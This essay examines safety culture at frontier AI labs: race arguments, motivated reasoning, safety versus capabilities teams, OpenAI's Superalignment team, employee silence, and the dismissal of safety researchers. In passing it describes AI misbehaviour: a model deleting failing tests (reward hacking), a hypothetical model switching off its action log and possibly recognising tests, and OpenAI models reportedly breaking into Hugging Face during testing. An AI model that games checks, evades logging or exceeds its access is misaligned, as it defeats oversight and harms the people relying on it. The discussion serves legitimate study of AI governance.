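This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each do what seems best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Holden Karnofsky, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, strongly rejects the comparison. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argued that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". If so, Anthropic can't make them slow down by slowing down itself. He added that he wouldn't want Anthropic to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked realistic, and that the situation could change. He wrote this in February. By the autumn, Amodei and Altman both publicly favored slowing down, which makes the rival argument harder for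 them to use, at least about each other.

### A belief that makes the job easier

Staff would have a motive to believe the argument even if it were false. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their beliefs conflict or when they act against a belief. "This could kill everyone" and "I am helping to build it" conflict sharply. An engineer can relieve the discomfort by quitting, which means losing her income, or by deciding that the risk is small, which is hard if she has seen alarming test results. She can also keep both her job and her estimate of the risk by adding a third belief, that someone less careful would build it anyway.

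In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a dull task had been enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20, apparently because only the $20 was enough to justify the lie. An AI researcher's high salary could similarly justify her work. But if she thinks of herself as someone who doesn't work for money, she needs another reason to do it.

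Motivated reasoning is the related habit of judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one would like to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the research in 1990 and concluded that people do this only as far as they can build a case that looks reasonable to them. The rival argument makes such a case easy to build, because every number in it is a guess. In the first row of the table, the engineer's work does harm. Suppose she then reads a damaging story about the rival and raises her estimate of its risk from 15% to 20%. She also thinks her team is rather good, so she raises its effect from 4 points to 6, and she lowers the risk added by the race from 0.5 points to 0.3. The gain is now 0.6 points, and the work lowers the total risk by 0.3. She could defend each change on its own, but together they reverse the result and give her a reason to stay.

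Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* noted the same incentive. Removing the automatic pause should make it easier for staff to report danger honestly, but it also means work can continue after they do.

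Critics have suggested that Anthropic's sincerity is part of the problem. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a similar argument that Anthropic really does believe nobody else is concerned enough, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that had paralyzed him when he worked there three years earlier. None of this shows how common motivated reasoning is among the staff, and Coxon, who thought they were locked in a race, believed their fear was real.

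A convenient belief can still be true. Doctors have a financial interest in thinking that medicine works, and it often does. Some people also accepted the rival argument before they had a job to justify. Altman did so in May 2015, so dissonance about working at OpenAI can't explain his email, though ambition might. A better test for an employee is whether she would accept the same argument, with the same numbers, from someone at the company she fears most.

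### What a careful company can change

Defenders of Anthropic reply that a leading company can also make its rivals safer, which the simple condition leaves out. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the risk under a rival from 15% to 14%, and the rival still has a 70% chance of leading. That reduces the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points. With the original 0.2, the total reduction is 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 points added by the race.

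There is some evidence that one company can influence how others handle risk. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Anthropic also says its framework led its staff to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that some competitors have added similar ones. It concedes that the framework produced less agreement about the risks than the company had hoped, and that governments have moved slowly.

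It is debatable how much of this required a frontier company. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR, an outside evaluator, before he worked at Anthropic. So an outsider could invent the policy, but a company had to be the first to adopt it, and rivals might have paid less attention to a small company. A frontier company's influence can also increase risk. If competitors copied Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, and the risk under them rose by a point, the 0.7-point gain would become a loss of the same size. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would have paused alone for long.

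The case from safety research is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Roose reported that Anthropic's founders first considered studying other companies' models, but decided they needed powerful ones of their own. Researchers who want to change how a frontier model is trained need access to one. Their methods can then help everyone, including companies that never cared about being careful. But the more a company succeeds in making its rivals safe, the less it gains by beating them, and if they all became as careful as Anthropic, its staff would have no safety reason to want to finish first.

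## Safety teams and capabilities teams

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that they need powerful models to do good safety research. In practice, one group of people usually builds the models and another looks for their dangers. Two people could join a lab with identical opinions, one on a capabilities team and the other on a safety team, and disagree two years later because they had spent that time looking at different things.

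### How a job shapes an opinion

In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives at a manufacturing company a long description of a steel firm and asked them to name its most important problem. Although the executives had been asked to think about the firm as a whole, five of the six in sales mentioned sales, compared with five of the other 17. James Walsh studied 121 managers in 1988 and found much less evidence that people focus on their own department's concerns.

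Safety and capabilities teams see different evidence because they do different work, and discussion among people who have all seen the same kind of evidence can make their views more extreme. Their measures of success also differ. A capabilities researcher can show that a benchmark score went up. A safety researcher succeeds when an accident doesn't happen, which nobody notices, or when she finds a flaw, which makes work for colleagues who were about to release the model. She may have to spend part of her time arguing that her job matters, and making that argument every week probably makes her believe it more.

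Safety and capabilities teams can describe the same event in different words. If a model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, a capabilities engineer might call this a bug and patch it. A safety researcher might call it reward hacking, meaning the model scored well without doing the task. She would want to know whether the patch stops the behavior or only makes it harder to detect.

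People outside the company reinforce these differences. Safety researchers talk with outside evaluators, academics and friends who do the same job at rival labs. Capabilities staff are more likely to hear about customers, who complain when a model refuses a harmless request but seldom praise a refusal.

Restricted access to information can keep the teams from correcting each other. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" even inside the company, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised." An engineer who doesn't know what the company has promised can't judge whether her safety colleagues are doing too much or too little.

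### One test result and two readings

Suppose a company is about to release a model that works unsupervised inside customers' computer systems. Safety researchers give it 1,000 simulated tasks that it could finish faster by switching off the log of its actions, and it switches off the log in four. Employees have also used the model for 3,000 real tasks and reported no problems.

The head of the capabilities team thinks the test overstates the danger, because the researchers designed it to tempt the model and customers won't. The head of the safety team thinks it may understate the danger, because the researchers tried only one temptation and the model may have recognized a test. She also thinks the 3,000 clean tasks prove little. If the model misbehaved in one real task out of every 1,000, the chance of seeing no incident in 3,000 would still be

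0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The clean record is therefore good evidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If customers run ten million tasks a day, that rate would produce 10,000 incidents daily. Employees also might not notice a model that had switched off its log.

Suppose a month's delay would let the company find and fix any flaw, at a cost of one unit in lost sales and lost lead. Releasing a model with a real flaw would cost ten units. The company should then release it now if the chance of a real flaw is below 10%. The two heads could disagree about that chance, or they could agree about it and disagree about how bad a flaw would be:

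| Whose estimate | Chance of a real flaw | Cost if real | Expected cost of releasing | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities head | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Release |
| Safety head, if she expects a flaw more | 40% | 10 | 4 | 1 | Wait |
| Safety head, if she fears a flaw more | 5% | 40 | 2 | 1 | Wait |

In a meeting, the safety head would argue for waiting whether the disagreement was about the chance of a flaw or the damage an intrusion would do. More testing could settle the first disagreement. It wouldn't change how much damage each person expects, although it could show that a flaw is so unlikely that both would release the model.

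Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic that many members of OpenAI's alignment team felt uncomfortable with how quickly the company launched GPT-4 and built it into other products, and thought their own safety work on it was insufficient.

Whoever decides which models count as "frontier" can also influence what outsiders see, even before anyone interprets a test. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Obsolete pointed out that the company had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the safety report that called it a frontier model.

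### OpenAI's "tribes" and the 2020 split

As early as 2019, Altman referred to OpenAI's factions as "tribes" in an email to staff, according to Hao and Warzel. Their article, as quoted in The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup*, described "two ideological extremes" at the company. In *Empire of AI*, Hao identifies three factions, which Intelligibberish (2026) summarizes as Exploratory Research, Safety and Startup. Exploratory Research wanted to advance the technology and Startup wanted to sell it, so even people who worked on capabilities could have different goals. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reported that some employees saw his drive to build a leading business as a betrayal of their mission.

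Some of the people most worried about safety were also in the greatest hurry to build larger models. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. Hao writes that Dario wanted a language model good enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could train it with their feedback. He argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually.

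Amodei's conflict with Altman had more to do with trust and control than with speed. The New Yorker's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, describes a ranked list of safety demands that Amodei gave Altman during negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. The first demand was to preserve the charter's promise to help a careful rival that was about to reach AGI. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. According to the article, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman doesn't remember this.

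The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Hilton found that OpenAI's safety team did not leave as a group. OpenAI's main alignment group, excluding interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), had seven members at the time of the split. When he wrote about them in 2022, four still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Someone who replied to him thought this was literally true but misleading, because many of those who left cared about safety but did other jobs, including engineering. Both accounts suggest that people's opinions and whom they trusted influenced which side they chose more than their team did.

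Hilton also thought that OpenAI's leaders, compared with their critics in alignment research, considered gradual AI progress more likely, had more hope that experiments would solve alignment, and worried more about malicious people getting hold of AGI. He expected clear evidence to change the leaders' minds. One critic objected that the worst failures would provide no such evidence in time, because a system could look fine in training and go wrong only once it was powerful. If the critic is right, someone who waits for experimental results will stay reassured until it is too late. But the critic's view is hard to test, since a model that behaves well doesn't count against it.

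A former employee in the same discussion recalled a safety argument for doing capabilities work early. If AI research went slowly while chips kept improving, someone could later scale up a system very suddenly, which would disrupt the world more than steady progress. The former employee thought this effect was real but that the downsides of speeding up had outweighed it. An OpenAI researcher who accepted the argument could see building a larger model as a contribution to safety.

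### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another longtime researcher, would lead the team in finding ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it had no solution to this problem and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The New Yorker estimated that this could be worth more than a billion dollars. Leike later told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

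*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work. One of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year or very little until the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could claim that it was still on schedule when it closed the team ten months after the promise.

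Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The company's total had probably grown since the announcement, so the team's share of the promised pool may have been somewhat larger, but still far below 20%.

OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, and five of them said access got worse after Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, never returned to work. The sources said that without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The New Yorker reported that when Leike complained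 to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

Members of OpenAI's team researching how to control superintelligence believed the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Refusing the team's requests for hardware doesn't by itself show that managers thought safety unimportant, because a team with paying customers can always point to a more urgent need. But research on controlling superintelligence has no customers or launch date, so it will usually lose out when managers allocate hardware by urgency.

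Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI told the roughly 25 people who remained that it was reassigning them. *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reports that the company wanted to integrate their work more deeply with its other research and had started doing so weeks earlier. If that is accurate, the reorganization began before Leike announced his departure.

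The kind of research was also due to change. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. A researcher who thinks harmless-looking models could become dangerous later would see this as a loss, even if the company kept her whole team.

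Leike ended by asking the colleagues who remained to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravitas their work called for (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Sutskever's old slogan had expressed excitement and loyalty to the mission, but Leike used the same belief, that AGI was coming, to argue for more caution.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned from OpenAI the same week as Leike but made her decision separately. She shared his concerns and had others of her own. Fortune reported her warning that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. People who work on present harms and people who fear extinction are both on the "safety" side, but they often want different things from the company.

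### The teams that closed later

In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024. He had seen no coordination, "just people sort of individually giving up". He had already left by then, but Goldman named ten people who had gone, including Sutskever and Leike, so his memory isn't the only evidence for much of the decline. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

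Even 30 people would have been only about 3% of a company with 1,000 employees. In a group that small, each departure makes it harder for those who remain to find a colleague who agrees with them, and the students in Asch's conformity experiments conformed far more often when they had no ally.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. He left partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company moved his staff to other teams and said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, which explains his departure better than the team's closure. If Brundage was right about the leaders, they agreed that the company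 was unprepared and still chose to continue.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has changed leaders several times. The company moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare team in spring 2025. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under one internal committee, whose leaders would rotate yearly to balance experience with fresh perspectives. Rotation could keep the leaders from settling into one view, but leaders with one-year terms may also find it harder to resist a determined executive. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness.

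The most recent closure was less alarming than it sounds. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had reassigned the Mission Alignment team's seven employees, whose job had been to promote OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was routine reorganization at a fast-moving company, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". A copy of TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, calls Achiam the former head of OpenAI's Alignment team, but that is a separate group that researches how to make models follow human intent.

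Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. That is a fair description of the organization chart, but it groups a research team that lost its leaders and promised resources with a small team that communicated the mission. Losing experienced people is more serious than losing a named team, which a company can quickly recreate.

### How other companies organize the work

Anthropic spreads safety work widely, though it also has dedicated teams, such as the oversight research team that Samuel Marks leads. A 2023 statement of its views divided its research into three areas: making models more capable, training them to be helpful and honest, and checking whether that training works. The second area serves both safety and capabilities, since a model that follows instructions better is safer in some ways and easier to sell. Concern has also spread beyond the safety teams. Coxon,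 who resigned over the danger, had worked on pretraining. But when nearly everyone at a company works on safety in some sense, staff can find it harder to see the company itself as a source of danger.

Google DeepMind has a separate safety organization, led by Anca Dragan. According to a 2024 post by Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Dragan, it includes a group that studies the risks of AGI and another that does safety training for current Gemini models. The first group can pursue questions that have no bearing on the next release, while the second works close to the people building it. This structure didn't guarantee openness. In April 2025, Obsolete noted that Google still hadn't published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available.

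Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group, where it said they would continue to support responsible development. Axios reported that Google had also dispersed staff from its responsibility teams, and that all of these companies argued that safety work shouldn't be done in isolation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a longer pattern in which idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and declares its work to be everyone's responsibility.

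xAI had a safety team of only two or three people for most of 2025, the Washington Post reported in February 2026. Musk has defended doing without a powerful safety department by saying that safety is everyone's job. This could be true at a company where engineers lose bonuses over unsafe releases. It is hard to check at a company with so few people whose main task is to look for problems.

### Whether the two groups believe different things

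Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares the risk estimates of safety and capabilities staff at a frontier company. The closest evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Still, 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

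Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents also knew the fewest safety concepts. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. A safety team would show the same pattern under either explanation, since its members hear these ideas daily and many joined because they already found them persuasive.

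A smaller survey suggests that people who work on the risks hold different beliefs. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asking how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30%. That is far above the 5% median from AI researchers in 2023, but those researchers were answering a narrower question. People who choose to work on a risk also usually think it is large, so the gap can't show how the job affected their beliefs.

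Inside the companies, how worried people are about AI isn't closely tied to which team they work on. Pachocki, Sutskever and Amodei all helped make OpenAI's models more capable while worrying about the danger. Much of the safety work that French-Owen saw at OpenAI dealt with practical harms, and an employee can do that work well without expecting AI to kill anyone. A capabilities researcher might well give a higher p(doom) than a safety researcher.

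A lot of the disagreement between safety and capabilities teams has nothing to do with the probability of catastrophe. A pretraining researcher and an alignment researcher who both put that probability at 25% can still differ over whether a particular test should stop a release, whether a rival would do worse, or who should get next quarter's chips. People on the same team are more likely to agree on these questions because they share deadlines and managers.

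### A separate team or a merged one

Critics of the reorganizations told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a voice in decisions. Superalignment was promised resources that it did not get. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes defended moving the team's researchers into the broader research arm. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can learn about a problem early, when it is easier to fix, and they may take her more seriously because they know her.

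Fixing a flaw depends on a safety researcher noticing it and managers acting on her warning. If a separate safety team noticed 60% of serious flaws and managers acted on 40% of its warnings, the company would fix 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the flaws. Safety researchers working within capabilities teams might notice only 40%, because they have picked up their colleagues' assumptions, but managers might act on 80% of their warnings, so the company would fix 32%.

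Both figures can fall over time. If the merged researchers become so used to their colleagues' way of thinking that they notice only 25% of flaws, the company fixes 20%, less than with the separate team at the start. If the separate team loses its most powerful supporter and managers act on only 20% of its warnings, the company fixes 12%. Superalignment's decline after Sutskever stopped coming to work resembles this second case. A merged team's decline would be harder to see, because its members would sincerely report fewer problems.

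Some evidence from banking suggests that a separate risk department can work when its head has real status. In 2013 Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared the strength and independence of risk departments at American bank holding companies, based partly on whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with stronger departments before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during the crisis. But cautious banks may simply have both hired powerful risk officers and made safer loans. A bank also finds out within a few years which loans were bad, while an AI safety team may warn about something that has never happened.

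Google DeepMind has both long-term researchers and staff who work on current models. This mixture could preserve some independence without giving up influence, as long as the second group doesn't gradually absorb the first. A company could also set a separate team's computing budget in advance, so the team doesn't have to compete with products for it every quarter. OpenAI's 20% pledge might have done this if it had specified an amount for each year.

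## Why employees keep concerns to themselves

A safety researcher can influence a release only if she tells someone what she has found. Management researchers have studied why employees in hospitals, factories and offices often keep concerns to themselves. Some of the reasons they describe apply more strongly at AI companies, where an employee may own millions of dollars in stock and can't discuss her work with outsiders.

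### Research on silence at work

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University proposed an explanation for why employees throughout an organization stay silent about its problems. Managers often dislike negative feedback. Many also assume that staff look after their own interests, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. So they make decisions centrally, rarely ask for opinions from below and react badly to those they hear. Employees talk this over and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous and isn't worth the effort.

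That paper was theoretical and presented no new data. Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as complainers or damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and about as many feared punishment.

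People also stay silent when nobody has threatened them. For a 2011 article, James Detert and Amy Edmondson drew on interviews with nearly 200 people at a large technology company, then surveyed workers elsewhere. They identified five unspoken rules. Employees believed they shouldn't criticize something the boss might have helped create, speak without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also assumed that speaking up would hurt their careers. People who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other influences, though surveys like these can't prove that the beliefs caused the silence.

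The rule about solid data fits AI risk poorly. An engineer who suspects that a model can tell when it is being tested may need months to prove it, and she can't offer a complete method for aligning superintelligence as a solution because nobody has one. If she waits for proof, the company may release the model first.

Edmondson is better known for her work on psychological safety, a shared belief that members of a team can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their errors, and that teams that learned more performed better. In an earlier study of hospital units, she found that well-led units recorded more drug errors, not fewer as she had expected, probably because nurses there were more willing to report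 them. By the same logic, an AI company with many internal safety complaints may be in better shape than one with none.

### Fear and futility

An employee's choice can be written as a comparison. She has reason to speak up if

chance of being heard × benefit > chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty

Suppose an engineer has found a flaw in a safety test. She values getting it fixed at 100 units and avoiding a stalled career at 200.

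| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers usually listen | 20% × 100 = 20 | 5% × 200 = 10 | Speak |
| The company has just punished a colleague | 20% × 100 = 20 | 15% × 200 = 30 | Stay silent |
| Managers ignored the last few warnings | 4% × 100 = 4 | 5% × 200 = 10 | Stay silent |
| Managers ignored them, but the risk of a penalty halves | 4% × 100 = 4 | 2.5% × 200 = 5 | Stay silent |
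| Managers listen, but she could lose a fortune in stock | 20% × 100 = 20 | 5% × 600 = 30 | Stay silent |

In the third row, the employee is no more afraid than in the first. She stays silent because she thinks her warning would achieve nothing, and a promise not to retaliate wouldn't address that. To change her mind, her managers would have to act on some warnings and let staff see that they had.

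OpenAI employees have had some reason to think this way. Twenty House Democrats say that two employees warned executives, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). According to the lawmakers, who cited the New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The two employees were apparently not penalized for speaking up, but anyone who heard about the exchange would still have thought her own concerns less likely to be heard. The break-in might then have made her more hopeful again, since it proved the two right.

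For an employee who thinks AI could kill everyone, even a tiny chance of preventing that would seem to justify losing a job, so silence among very worried staff needs explaining. One reason is that the whole world would share the benefit of a warning, while only the employee would risk her job. Another is the argument that rivals would keep going anyway, which makes a warning that stops only her own employer look pointless.

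She may also expect somebody else to speak. If four colleagues have seen the same result and each has a 50% chance of raising it, the chance that none of them will is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. She could reasonably decide that her warning would probably be redundant, but if all five of them reason this way, nobody will raise the result.

Few people make calculations like these before a meeting. The rules that Detert and Edmondson found are closer to habits, and an employee can carry them from an old job to a new one where they no longer apply.

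### Equity and the 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity, which is stock they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring and wouldn't sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns, estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. He first described his decision publicly on the forum LessWrong.

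After Piper's report, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides.

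AIWI repeats a LessWrong estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The others are not necessarily still bound, because OpenAI sent its notice widely and some people may have been released without saying so publicly.

The agreements probably did little to silence people who still worked at OpenAI, because many wouldn't have known about them. But they did limit what outsiders could learn. Former employees are among the best sources on any lab, and before May 2024 those from OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticize the company. Their silence in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

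Current staff have a simpler financial worry. Someone who owns a lot of her employer's stock loses money if her warning damages the company, even if nobody punishes her for it.

### Secrecy and the risk of being identified

Every frontier company has secrets worth stealing, so it has to limit what staff can share. These limits also make it harder to raise a concern. Under a need-to-know rule, an employee sees only what her job requires, and she can't object to a danger she never hears about. If she does see an alarming result, few others will have seen it, so she is easier to identify as the source if she tells a newspaper. Investigators can quickly interview everyone if 12 people had access, but not if 3,000 did.

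Software has made it easier for companies to trace leaks. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and work out who had seen the information. At a company where employees communicate mainly through Slack, such a tool has access to much of what they say to one another about their work.

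Confidentiality rules can also end up restricting opinions. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is enforcing its rules against leaking or retaliating against an employee. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it wasn't clear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety and was an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier.

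Aschenbrenner gave his side in June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members and received a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive, which he considered normal practice. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

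An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they hadn't led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company might have a real rule against sharing documents, ignore most breaches, and look closely only at the files of someone who has annoyed its executives. In that case, Aschenbrenner would have broken the rule and also lost his job because of the memo. His colleagues couldn't easily find out whether the breach or the memo mattered more, so a cautious one might have decided to stop both sharing documents and writing to the board.

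### Losing influence

Some people stay silent because they want to be useful later. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what staff privately told the consultancy Gladstone AI. The US State Department had commissioned Gladstone to report on AI and national security, and Gladstone's team spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another worried that a lab that expected AGI soon had no adequate way to contain it. Others thought capable hackers could steal their company's models.

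Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people believed they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Gladstone didn't name the employees or say which companies they worked for. It used their worries to argue for government action, so it had a reason to pick the most alarming ones. Its account also doesn't show how common such worries were.

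A researcher can reasonably stay quiet about a modest problem, because embarrassing her company over it may exclude her from decisions about a much worse one later. But the same reasoning will apply next year, when she is more senior, has more influence to protect and can still imagine a more important decision ahead, so she will never use her influence if she follows it every time.

### What happened to people who spoke

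AIWI has collected 22 cases from AI and technology companies, six of them about people who gave their names. The consequences of speaking up varied a lot. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but hasn't found another job. Shane Jones complained that a Microsoft image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, and still works there. Timnit Gebru's manager had approved her paper on the risks of AI language models before Google executives blocked its publication. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. More than 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her.

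All six tried internal channels before they went outside, and AIWI found that every case led to some change at the company. But these people became well known partly because they achieved something. If a manager fixes a problem quietly, or ignores it and the employee gives up, there is no public case to collect. Only Kokotajlo's case involved both a company trying to build AGI and the dangers of AGI itself, so the six cases are weak evidence of how an alignment researcher would fare today.

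In the other 16 cases, dated between March 2025 and February 2026, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. Six cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing said the company had cut testing time from months to days. AIWI judged that internal channels in all 16 cases either didn't exist, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. However, AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm or correct the details. The growing number of anonymous cases could mean that more staff are afraid to be identified, or that more reporters now cover the labs.

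### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability (keeping a model's written reasoning clear and honest enough for people to catch misbehavior), and both had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use). She also coined the term "pacing", which gave the July open letter its name. All three had posted on X in September in favor of pacing or about safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

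OpenAI first said that the three safety team members it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, without linking the dismissals to Hugging Face or to METR, which it had asked to examine the incident. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

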